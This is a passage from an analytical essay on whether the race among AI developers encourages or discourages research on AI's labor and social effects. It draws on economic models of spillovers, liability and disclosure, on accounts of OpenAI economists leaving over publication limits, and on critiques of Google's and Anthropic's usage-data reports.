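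Google's hire soon led to published research. Imas wrote that he joined Google DeepMind to develop a research program on the economics of AGI. His group's first paper, written with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, argues that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before they appear in employment. It also argues that the economy will change most when AI agents become good at working together, an ability most benchmarks don't measure. This is impact research that could inform a legislator who watches only the unemployment rate.

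The hiring of economists supports the claim that outside pressure produces impact research more clearly than the claim that competition does. Tiku links the hiring to public anxiety and political backlash. A single dominant developer would face those too, and might well hire the same economists. Competition adds the fear that legislators will call on a rival's expert instead. Google and Anthropic hired within months of each other, as one would expect if they were competing for influence or if both were responding to the same angry voters.

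California's law on advanced AI shows what a company's influence on lawmakers can achieve. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. According to a statement by Amodei, Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. However, the usefulness of such access depends on who is in power. Kahn describes Trump administration officials as skeptical of or hostile to Anthropic's positions, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of exaggerating dangers to win rules that suited it. Lawmakers' demand for evidence also does not guarantee that companies will publish findings that are uncomfortable for them. Google released a report in July 2026 that found AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines.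 Some outsiders doubt how independent such research can be.

### Recruitment

A developer that takes social consequences seriously may find it easier to hire. Top engineers can choose among employers that all pay extremely well, so even a weak preference for a responsible one could affect where they go. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, called the contest for engineers "one-sided", although rivals were offering enormous pay and imposing strict noncompete agreements. Amodei also tries to use recruitment to put pressure on those rivals. According to a Fortune headline, he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why. He is quoted as saying that the other company "gets really sick of it" after this has happened five times.

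If enough of those people gave the neglect of social effects as their reason, a developer would have to respond or lose staff. There is little sign that they do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company's reputation rests mainly on safety. An engineer who worries about losing control of AI will look for a strong alignment team and may never ask about labor economics.

Recruitment affects impact research more directly when developers compete for impact researchers. Hitzig had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI before joining the Anthropic Institute, so a developer that neglects this work can lose the people who do it. But Tiku lists better pay and possible stock options among the attractions for academics, alongside data and computing power, and a rival can match the pay without being as committed to the research. As a developer grows richer, it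 becomes harder to tell who has come for the mission. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic was asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Amodei was reportedly concerned that AI workers were putting money first.

### Product knowledge

Some impact research is useful to the developer whether or not anyone outside reads it. If Anthropic's Economic Index showed that accountants had started to use Claude for tax research but still did their audits by hand, a sales manager would know which product to pitch and an engineer would know which weakness to fix. Anthropic says its Societal Impacts team uses what it learns "to improve our models and products". In one project, the team analyzed millions of interactions with AI agents to see how much freedom people give them, how that changes as people gain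 experience, and in which fields the agents work. These findings would be useful both to scholars of automation and to anyone deciding which agent to build next.

This is probably the most dependable of the four mechanisms, because it doesn't require customers, voters or recruits to notice the research. It also makes the research hard to separate from the race, since a developer that stopped studying usage would know less about its market than its rivals. But the developer could learn all of this without publishing it.

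Usage data also leave out much of what society needs to know. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. When policymakers approached her at a summit in India, she had to explain the limits of such data. A worker's conversations won't show "whether [an outsourced] worker is about to be replaced by an AI agent", she told Tiku. The people who lose most from AI may never use it. A developer that studies its users to sell more will learn a lot about people who keep their jobs and use AI in them, but much less about those who don't.

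### What kind of care competition rewards

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how rivalry can encourage investment in safety. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. Such an accident damages the agency's reputation or brings a penalty, so more safety training lowers its costs. An agency can pay for training that helps only itself, and the developer can pay for training that helps every agency.

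An agency with lower costs takes business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain and ignores their loss, so it invests more in safety than the agencies would choose if they were maximizing their joint profit. In Tsoy's formulas, the return an agency sees is

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

times the return to the whole industry, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If doubling the training data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, each agency then aims for about 53% more data than joint profit would justify.

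More competition doesn't always bring more safety. With the same values, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of data each aims for by 17%, because each sells less and has less to gain from lower costs. Once there are enough agencies, the developer's own investment can make up for this, since one safer model serves them all.

The developer may still invest too little in safety, because it bargains over fees with each agency separately and keeps only part of the benefit its safety work creates. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but separate bargaining doesn't lead to that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in the developer's position, so the discouraging result applies to them and the encouraging one to their customers. But Tsoy's main model has a single developer, so it can't show whether a race between developers would help.

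The result also doesn't carry over well to impact research. In Tsoy's model, investment depends on how much safety work can save the firms that use AI. A study of layoffs doesn't save a travel agency anything, and if the saving is zero, the formulas give no additional investment by anyone.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) draws a similar line between frequent accidents and rare catastrophes. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favors compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes, expects fierce competition to produce plenty of investment in preventing frequent accidents that cost customers money, such as a chatbot inventing a company policy. Developers try hard to stop models from making things up, because whoever succeeded would gain a large advantage. But preventing a rare catastrophe gives a developer no reliable edge over its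 rivals, because the catastrophe may never happen anyway.

Harms that build up slowly across many people are also hard for customers to notice. Trout mentions data collection whose long-term effects most users don't know about, and chatbots that gradually reinforce a user's delusions. Many subjects of impact research are like this. A company will hear within a day that its chatbot promised someone a refund, but if a thousand companies each hire one fewer junior analyst, no single customer will see a change worth complaining about. Customers can't demand research on such an effect until someone has done the research that reveals it.

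### Whether rivals follow

A race to the top also requires the leader's good conduct to put its rivals at a disadvantage. Trout notes that customers often judge an industry as a whole, which lets careless firms benefit from the higher standards of careful ones. The studies reviewed in the paper also find that reputation becomes a weaker incentive as competition increases. In the worked example, T would then no longer go to one developer alone. If Anthropic's research made people trust AI in general, OpenAI and Google would share the benefit without funding the research, and they can also read the Economic Index for free.

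AI developers have followed one another into economics research more than into broader research on society. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all now employ prominent economists to work on AI's effects. But when The Verge profiled Anthropic's Societal Impacts team in December 2025, it found no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors. By contrast, other developers soon copied the safety policy that Anthropic had published more than two years earlier.

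## The view that firms would neglect this research without a race

Anthropic's rivals may lack a counterpart to its Societal Impacts team simply because such a team costs more than it brings in. Workers, teachers and legislators gain the most from research on AI's social effects but don't pay for it, so even a developer with no rivals would do too little of it.

### Who gains from a study

Suppose a study of how AI changes the careers of junior accountants costs $10 million and is worth $100 million to society, because colleges can change their courses sooner and governments can retrain the right people. The developer that runs it gets $5 million of that benefit, in goodwill and a better idea of what accounting firms will buy. The other $95 million is a spillover, meaning a benefit or harm that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. Society would come out $90 million ahead, but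 the developer would lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the study. A monopolist that got the same $5 million wouldn't run it either, because the calculation doesn't depend on having rivals.

The classic version of this argument comes from the economist Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Arrow counted any production of knowledge as invention and expected private firms to do too little of it. Research is risky, a firm can keep only part of the value of what it learns, and knowledge costs very little to share once someone has it. If the firm charges for its findings, some people who could have used them at almost no extra cost go without, but if it gives them away, it can't recover what it spent.

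Selling information is hard in any case, because buyers can't judge its worth without seeing it and no longer need to pay once they have. Anyone trying to sell the accountant study to a college would have this problem. A patent can protect a new chip, but not the fact that accounting firms are hiring fewer graduates.

Risk probably matters least here. Arrow noted that a large corporation can act as its own insurer by running many small projects, and $10 million is small for a leading developer. The bigger problem is that much impact research resembles basic research, which is useful mainly as an input to other people's research and which Arrow expected firms to neglect most. For example, a table of which occupations use AI for which tasks is very useful to an outside economist who can combine it with payroll records, but the developer that compiled it gets little from the economist's paper.

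Arrow also concluded that a monopolist would have less reason to invent than an inventor who licenses to a competitive industry. His comparison covers inventions that cut production costs, and it sets aside the problem of copying. If whoever controlled an invention could earn $60 million from the market, an inventor licensing it to a competitive industry could collect all $60 million in royalties. A monopolist already earning $40 million would gain only $20 million. Even the licensing inventor never collects more than the benefit to society, and for major inventions collects less. Impact research seldom cuts production costs, so this result applies to it only loosely, but the result does not support the hope that a developer without rivals would invest more in knowledge.

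A monopolist can have a stronger incentive to do the study than a developer with rivals, depending on who gets the other $95 million. If it all goes to students, workers and governments, the monopolist still won't do the study. But if $12 million would go to rival developers, because the findings make employers more comfortable with AI in general, a monopolist that had taken over those rivals' business would receive $17 million and do the study. Having several developers can therefore reduce research even if none of them is racing, because part of the benefit from each one's research would go to the others.

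Governments are among those hurt most when nobody does the research. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks, including effects on labor markets, emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. Arrow's argument suggests that the evidence is slow because of a market failure, since the public is harmed by the delay but the developers that could shorten it would have to pay for the studies. Bengio and colleagues also note that most risk management is still voluntary, which leaves developers largely free to decide how much to find out.

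### The cost of knowing

The accountant study has some benefit for its developer. Other studies could leave a developer worse off even if they cost nothing to run, because a firm that documents a harm may face lawsuits, new rules or bad press.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, can either encourage or discourage a firm from doing this research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI tutor does lasting damage to students' learning, at a total cost of $100 million. A redesign would prevent this for $20 million, and a $3 million study would show whether the tutor is harmful. Without the study, the redesign isn't worthwhile, since it costs twice the expected harm of $10 million. With the study, the developer redesigns the tutor only if it proves harmful, so the expected cost is $3 million plus 10% of $20 million, or $5 million, and society is better off than without the study.

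Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The developer then faces the same costs as society, so it runs the study. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so the developer's choice depends largely on what courts expect of a firm that never studied the risk. If they ask what a firm aware of the danger would have done, skipping the study has an expected cost of $10 million, and the study is still worthwhile. If they ask only what was reasonable given what the developer knew, a developer that skipped the study saves $5 million and owes nothing for the harm, because a redesign wasn't worthwhile at a 10% risk.

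The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). As Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarize the results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), strict liability leads firms to do the right amount of research and take the right amount of care, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details. In a separate paper, Kaplow and Shavell argued that a negligence rule can even lead to too much research, because a firm that meets the required standard escapes liability.

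Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance to the analysis and find that it can make ignorance attractive under either rule. A cautious firm that investigates may learn that its product is the dangerous kind and have to pay for more care or more expensive insurance. If it doesn't investigate, it can insure at the average rate. Liability also has less effect when the firm couldn't afford to pay damages or when victims can't trace the harm to it.

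Liability law doesn't cover many of the effects that impact research studies. A family might sue over a chatbot that fed a relative's delusions, but an accountant generally has no claim against the company whose software made the job unnecessary. Stricter liability could therefore encourage research on harms to identifiable users, but it does very little to encourage research on job losses, where developers mainly fear how legislators and the press will react to their findings.

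Having to publish results can also discourage firms from doing research. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and hides bad news. Customers become somewhat suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a firm that is hiding something from one that never looked. Suppose good news would raise profits by $8 million, bad news would lower them by $6 million, and the two are equally likely. Ignoring customers' suspicion, a study is worth $4 million to a firm that can hide bad news but only $1 million to a firm that can't. If the study costs $2 million, only the firm that can hide bad news will run it.

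Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because firms that are allowed to stay silent learn more about their products' risks but disclose less of what they learn. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, since customers know the firm will compensate them and have no reason to care about the risk. The model covers harm to a firm's own customers. When the harm falls on outsiders, such as displaced workers, customers have even less reason to punish a firm for staying silent.

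### Meta's research on its users

Internal research can harm the company that does it, as Meta's did. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. On a slide from 2019, researchers at the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The finding came from girls' survey answers and didn't establish that Instagram had caused the problem. The company, then called Facebook, replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. It added that teenage girls who struggled with other problems in the research, such as loneliness, more often said that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

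Dozens of US states sued Meta in October 2023, using its internal research to support their claim that it had misled the public about the dangers its platforms posed to young people. School districts were also suing. According to their court filing, which became public in November 2025, Meta ran a project in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts alleged that Meta ended the project instead of publishing the result. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed.

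Whoever is right about that project, Meta's voluntary research became evidence against the company. If Meta had never surveyed teenagers, there would have been no such slides to leak. Leaks and court orders work much like the compulsory disclosure in Polinsky and Shavell's model, since a firm that expects them can't count on hiding bad news. An AI developer's lawyers could reasonably cite Meta's experience as a reason not to study how chatbots affect lonely users.

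None of this requires a race, because a monopolist can face the same lawsuits and hearings. Bad press is a partial exception, because customers who read that one developer's chatbot harms students can switch to a rival's. Competition therefore makes a damaging finding about one product worse for its developer, but it doesn't have this effect when the finding is about AI in general.

### When the answer wouldn't change the decision

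A firm may leave some research undone because it would act the same way whatever it learned. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model a similar situation in *The AI Layoff Trap* to explain why employers that use AI would keep replacing workers even if they could all see that unemployed people buy less.

In the model, N identical companies sell to the same market, and each chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the company an amount s, the gap between a worker's wage and the cost of AI. It also gets harder as the company goes on, at a rate k. Each displaced worker spends less, which reduces the sales of all the companies together by ℓ. This is the demand spillover. The company that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of the loss, and its competitors bear the rest. It therefore automates a share of

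(s − ℓ/N)/k,

whereas the share that would maximize the companies' combined profit is

(s − ℓ)/k.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the companies' goods, and new income replaces 30% of lost wages. Then s is 0.7 of a wage and ℓ is 0.35. With k at 1, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks, which is the best share for the companies as a group. Two competitors each automate 52.5%, and seven each automate 65%. The share approaches 70%, twice the best level, as the number of companies grows.

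Companies automate too much even when they foresee that both workers and owners will end up worse off than they would with less automation. Competitors' choices affect a company's sales but not which share of automation is most profitable for it. Each company's best choice is therefore the same whatever the others do, and an agreement to hold back would collapse unless someone could enforce it. More productive AI increases the excess automation, because each company also tries to take sales from the others by producing more, and these gains cancel out when every company does it.

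Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the lost demand that falls on other companies, or ℓ(1 − 1/N). With seven companies, the tax is 30% of a wage and lowers each company's automation from 65% to 35%. A universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change the amount of automation in the model, because neither affects the gain from automating one more task. Retraining would reduce excess automation by replacing more of the lost income.

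The result depends on displaced workers losing income for some time. If they quickly found jobs that paid as well, ℓ would be zero and the companies would automate the right amount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that too few workers had been displaced for the effect to show up in data, and that it might stay too small to detect if workers find new jobs fast enough. The model also has only one industry and one period.

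The formulas imply, though this isn't stated in the paper, that research on automation's effects is worth less to a competing firm than to a monopolist. Information that can't change a firm's choice is worth little to that firm. Suppose a study found that each automated task costs the market 0.45 of a wage in lost sales, not 0.35. A monopolist would cut its automation from 35% to 25%. Each of seven competitors would cut its automation only from 65% to about 63.6%, because each bears just a seventh of the additional loss. Per task, the monopolist would gain 49 times as much profit from adjusting to the finding as each competitor would. If the study were expensive, none of the seven would pay for it, although together they might benefit a great deal.

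The view that firms would neglect this research without a race applies first to employers. An accounting firm won't fund research on unemployment that would barely change its own hiring plans. An AI developer might find the research more useful, because a study could affect more of its decisions, such as which products to build and what to tell governments. But if the developer would sell the same product to the same employers whatever the study found, it has little reason to fund the study either.

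*The AI Layoff Trap* supports only part of the view that competition is not to blame. In the model, the excess automation disappears under monopoly, so competition causes it. But the competition is among many employers in the same market, with no prize for being first. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down, there would be just as many accounting firms, and each would still ignore most of the demand it destroyed by automating.

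### How spillovers and the race combine

A developer can lose most of the value of its research to others and be in a race at the same time. Trout lists the spillovers of safety research and the race for market share as separate distortions in the AI industry. The contest formula used to illustrate crowding out shows how two such problems can make each other worse. In that formula, total spending on speed is

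X = V(N − 1)/(Nv),

where V is the prize for winning and v is what a developer gets back from each unit of research. Spending on speed depends on V divided by v, so halving what a firm keeps from a study does as much damage as doubling the prize. With two developers and a pool of 4 units, the results are:

| Case | Prize (V) | Private return (v) | Spent on speed | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
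| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Prize doubles | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Private return halves | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |

Either change alone reduces research by 1 unit, but together they eliminate all 3. Starting from the bottom row, undoing either change restores 2 units, and then undoing the other restores the third. Someone who blames the race and someone who blames spillovers could therefore each claim to explain two-thirds of the loss. It makes little sense to ask which is the real cause, because the effect of each depends on the other.

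The formula exaggerates what ending the race would achieve, because it assumes developers can spend only on speed or research. The race matters for studies that pay for themselves but return less than speed does. If executives' time is so scarce that another dollar spent on speed brings in $1.50, the race crowds out studies that return between $1 and $1.50 per dollar. Spillovers affect how many studies fall in that range. A study that would return $2.40 if the developer kept all the commercial benefit returns only $1.20 if half of it goes to rivals, so the developer would drop it in a race but run it otherwise. The accountant study returns 50 cents per dollar, so the developer wouldn't run it even if the race slowed. For it to break even, the developer would have to keep at least twice as much of the value, or someone else would have to help pay.

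## The view that the race changes what is studied and published

The accountant study might not help the public much even if a developer paid for it. Executives could have their economists measure the hours accountants save instead of the jobs they lose, or keep the findings on job losses inside the company. People who hold this view worry more about these choices than about the size of the budget.

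Selective publication is hard to detect from outside. Suppose a developer's economists complete 20 sound studies in a year, ten with encouraging results and ten with troubling ones. The company publishes all ten encouraging studies and six of the troubling ones. Of the 16 studies the public sees, 62.5% are encouraging, compared with 50% of all 20. All 16 are accurate, the company can truthfully say that it publishes bad news, and its research budget hasn't changed. To notice the bias, an outsider would have to learn about the four unpublished studies, usually from an insider willing to talk. OpenAI is the best-documented case because several of its researchers have left and some have explained why.

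### OpenAI's economic research team

OpenAI's economists once belonged to AGI Readiness, a group that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. Miles Brundage led the group, and Pamela Mishkin led its economists. On October 22, 2024, OpenAI (2024) named Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor and former Biden administration official, as its first chief economist. The next day Brundage announced that he was leaving, that the economists would move under Chatterji, and that the rest of AGI Readiness would join other teams.

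In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he thought important. He accepted that a company may reasonably limit what its staff publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but for him the constraints had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased. He thought policy research belongs outside companies more often than safety and security research does.

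Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left the team in September 2025, and WIRED reported his departure in December. According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, four unnamed sources told WIRED that at least two of the team's employees had quit out of frustration over what they saw as censorship. The sources said the company had grown more guarded about research suggesting that AI could harm the economy.

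Cunningham's account comes from an internal farewell message, which WIRED's sources relayed and other outlets retold in milder and stronger forms. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that he described a tension between serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. According to Futurism, he wrote that the team was turning away from real research and acting as a propaganda arm. eWeek's milder version is closer to the phrase that both outlets are paraphrasing, and it describes a tension that a research team could live with for years.

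After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded to the concerns in an internal message seen by WIRED. According to eWeek, which quotes the message, Kwon didn't think the company should avoid hard subjects, but he wrote that because OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that economists should propose remedies along with bad news, or that they should hold back bad news until they have a remedy. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, denied that the company suppresses research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. The expansion doesn't rebut the complaint, since a team can grow while its managers become stricter about what it publishes.

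Mishkin left in May 2026. Her public criticism, in Tiku's article, is about what a developer's data can show and not about censorship.

The team has kept publishing, and some of its findings are uncomfortable. In April 2026, four months after the WIRED report, OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* covered more than 900 occupations, which make up nearly all US employment. It put 18% of jobs at relatively high risk of automation in the short term and said another 24% might see employment decline. A company that banned bad news about jobs wouldn't have released those figures. *New AI economics brief issue 1* notes that OpenAI also published a test in which a rival's model, Claude 4.1 Opus, came close to matching professionals on well-specified tasks.

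The April study was presented as less alarming than its numbers. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), based on an early look at the study, led with the finding that workers in the most vulnerable jobs already use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as less exposed workers do. OpenAI's policy newsletter, *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), reported that workers at higher risk are no more worried about losing their jobs than most others. People can be calm about a job that is about to disappear, so this finding doesn't show that those workers' jobs are safe.

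In June, *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) extended the analysis to Europe. A month later, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages in its sample concerned tasks that historically belonged to another occupation. Chin and Richmond suggest that AI may broaden people's roles. But if a sales manager now writes advertisements with ChatGPT, the firm may also need one fewer copywriter, and the messages would not show that loss.

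This record rules out a blanket ban on troubling findings, but it is consistent with either a tilt like the one in the example of the 20 studies or no tilt.

### Approval before publication

A company can control what its researchers publish without altering their results. A manager can keep asking for more review until a finding is out of date. A researcher who expects a refusal can pick a safer topic, in which case there is no rejected paper to leak.

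Brundage offers the strongest testimony on this point because he wrote under his own name about his own experience, and in the same post he encouraged people to work at OpenAI. But he was describing publication in general and named no economic study that the company had blocked. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, recalls a related dispute in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticized Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a safety paper that was implicitly critical of OpenAI.

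Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry wouldn't let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so nobody can check whether the papers were troubling, badly argued or full of confidential details. Carson also chairs a super PAC, a political fund that can raise unlimited sums, whose backers include Anthropic and employees of leading AI companies, so he may care which of those companies looks bad. But his general argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge. He says Exxon wouldn't let its employees write whatever they like about climate change, and he sees no reason to expect more of an AI company.

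Some review is useful because it can catch a privacy breach or a bad regression. Academic journals turn papers down too, but a company's reviewers have a stake in the findings. Outsiders can't test whether those reviewers would have approved the same method if it had produced the opposite result.

Chatterji's defense that quick publication helps while decisions are still open has some force, because journals can take years. But outside criticism then arrives after the headlines. One OpenAI study reported that 98% of the company's employees had used Codex, its coding agent, in the past month, compared with 17% of users in other organizations and 1% of individual users. The study presented OpenAI's habits as a preview of how work elsewhere will change. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* objects that these employees get unlimited use and probably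 joined because they like AI. It also objects to measuring work in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, because coding agents use more of them per request whether or not they get more done. Outsiders could make these criticisms only because OpenAI had published the study.

### Questions that private data can answer

Usage data can bias research even without censorship. A developer's economists have a record of what people ask its models that no university can match, so they write papers about it. OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"* lists layoffs and the distribution of economic power among the team's subjects, but it describes the labor market work as "using our data". A chat log shows that someone asked for help with payroll, but not whether the employer then left a vacancy unfilled.

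Mishkin gave that warning to policymakers in India. Even the simpler question of whether AI did a task or helped a person do it is hard to answer. Alex Martin Richmond, the economist behind the jobs framework, explained why at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). When she gives Codex an analysis to do, she has to check the result, which is a task she didn't have before, so it isn't obvious whether to call that automation.

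Google's report of July 2026 is a good test of how far such data can go. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), including Imas, analyzed about 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI from two weeks in April. They grouped the interactions and matched the groups to official lists of occupations and tasks, using a method similar to Anthropic's. They found people using AI in 68% of occupations, which account for about 88% of US employment. In the median occupation with any use, people used it for 21% of the tasks.

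Axios' *Google* (2026) reported that AI "has yet to become the job-automating force many workers fear". The underlying finding was that most users wanted a draft, a correction, an idea or a fact. In fewer than 10% of conversations about non-routine mental work, such as creative design, users tried to have the AI complete a task from start to finish. For routine mental work, the share was more than a quarter.

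These data can support the claim that people who chat with Gemini mostly ask for help. Iscenko and colleagues go further and write that they found no evidence in ATLAS that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. That is true, but their data could hardly have contained such evidence, because the sample leaves out Google's coding agents and the content of paid requests from other companies' software, including business use through Google Cloud. An employer that wanted to replace a team of clerks would probably use one of these products rather than a chat window.

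Suppose ten bookkeepers at one firm each send 20 requests a week to the Gemini app, and 10% of the requests ask it to complete a whole task. The firm then buys software that runs on Google's paid service and completes 1,000 tasks a week, and it lays off six of the bookkeepers. The other four keep using the app as before.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers employed | 10 | 4 |
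| Requests in Google's sample | 200 | 80 |
| Of these, requests for a whole task | 20 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Tasks completed by the paid software, outside the sample | 0 | 1,000 |
| Automated share of all AI use | 10% | 93% |

The firm has automated most of its bookkeeping, and the share that a study like Google's would report hasn't moved.

Anthropic's data suggest that the omission matters. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reports the Google figures alongside Anthropic's from November 2025. Anthropic classified 45% of conversations in its chat app as automation, but 75% of the records from customers who connect their own software to its models. This gap suggests that a sample made up mostly of chats misses the most automated kind of use. Google's 10% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 45%, because the two companies define automation differently.

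The 21% figure needs similar care. Google counted a task as one that people do with AI if at least 25 users worldwide did it in the sample. More tasks would meet that threshold in a larger sample. But 25 users worldwide is very few, and the typical member of an occupation may use AI for far less than a fifth of the job.

Iscenko and colleagues disclose nearly all of this. They list the missing products, say that people who haven't adopted AI aren't represented, and accept that ATLAS is of little use for judging whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring. The report's bias comes from its choice of subject rather than from concealment, since a developer finds it easiest to write about its own users. To study people who have lost their jobs, an economist needs payroll records and job advertisements, which a developer has no special advantage in getting.

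### Scholars who may want a job or data

Developers can also influence people they don't employ. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that just knowing tech companies are hiring can narrow what academics study and recommend. He was speaking from his former office at MIT, and he thought most people on that floor could imagine a future at Anthropic. This is one person's impression, but a young economist with a damning paper about a possible employer might well soften the abstract.

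In May 2026 Casper publicly promised never to work for a Big Tech company, in response to a friend on Capitol Hill who claimed that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. The claim is second-hand, but if it is right, a scholar who avoids ties to developers gives up some influence as well as the salary.

Molly Kinder thinks it would be a real loss if Imas, Jones and Korinek couldn't speak freely in their new jobs, because few experts understand AI deeply and are also trusted by the public and other specialists. She is also confident that they will push their employers to release more data. Both could happen, which would leave independent economists with better evidence but fewer prominent colleagues to help interpret it.

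Developers can attach conditions to the access they give outside scholars. In its *Economic Research Exchange request for proposals*, OpenAI says it will judge proposals partly by their relevance to its own team's priority questions. Participants don't get conversation data, and they must coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which may mean only a privacy check and advance notice to the press office. Still, OpenAI received nearly 500 applications, so many scholars have had a reason to think about which questions the company would like.

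Working outside an AI company can also limit researchers. When Brundage left, OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Meyer reports that Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. Cunningham now works at METR, where OpenAI doesn't review his work but he no longer has access to its records. Windfall Trust reports that he and his coauthors have modeled how AI might speed up its own development, and that they ask developers for more data on computing power and staff numbers to calibrate the model.

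### Whether the race is responsible

A developer without rivals would also guard its image, and for some findings it would have more reason to. Suppose a study showed that AI in general is shutting graduates out of office jobs, and publishing it would lead to rules that cost the industry $90 million. One of three equal developers would lose $30 million, while a monopolist would lose all $90 million. A monopolist could also keep the finding secret more easily, because no other company would hold similar records. When there are several developers, one can say what another would prefer to leave out, and OpenAI, for example, can't stop Amodei from warning about job losses.

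Competition mainly gives a developer reason to hide information that rivals could use. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting METR's evidence on the pace of its research. It doesn't explain well why a developer would hold back a study of unemployment, because the study wouldn't help a rival such as Google build a better model. Competition does also give a company reason to hide damaging findings about its own product, such as the AI tutor.

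AI companies' wish to protect sales doesn't explain much here either. Employers are the main buyers of AI for knowledge work, and a study that found job losses might make AI more attractive to an employer that hopes to cut its payroll. Such a study would upset workers and voters.

The Washington Post's *AI's economic reckoning* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company about to go public has good reason to avoid anything that might bring new rules. But Brundage left almost two years before that report, and Cunningham about ten months before, so the planned listings are unlikely to explain their complaints.

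As a motive, political goodwill fits the evidence best. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which relies on WIRED for this, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control. The company's chief economist therefore worked for the person responsible for its standing with governments. OpenAI was at the center of Stargate, a huge data center project backed by the Trump administration, whose officials disliked warnings like Anthropic's. A monopolist would want those officials' support too, so the race doesn't create the motive. It probably does make their support more valuable, since a year's delay in getting a permit does more harm when a rival is also building.

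The timing also counts against rivalry as the main cause. If fear of losing its lead had made OpenAI cautious about publishing, the complaints should have started when the lead was shrinking fastest. But Brundage complained in October 2024 and Cunningham left in September 2025, both before OpenAI declared its "code red" over Google's progress. Brundage blamed the company's high profile, and Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "the leading actor".

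Anthropic competes with OpenAI for the same customers but still talks more openly about job losses, perhaps because candor helps set it apart. Competition may therefore push one developer to publish more and another to publish less, in which case easing it would affect the two differently.

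## Does being first bring a lasting advantage?

Anthropic and OpenAI may respond to competition differently, but neither would give up much for a lead that vanished in a few weeks. The crowding-out view therefore holds only if the prize for being first is large, because in the contest model, spending on speed rises in proportion to the prize. The prize depends on how long a lead lasts and how much the leader can earn from it in that time.

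### What protects a first mover

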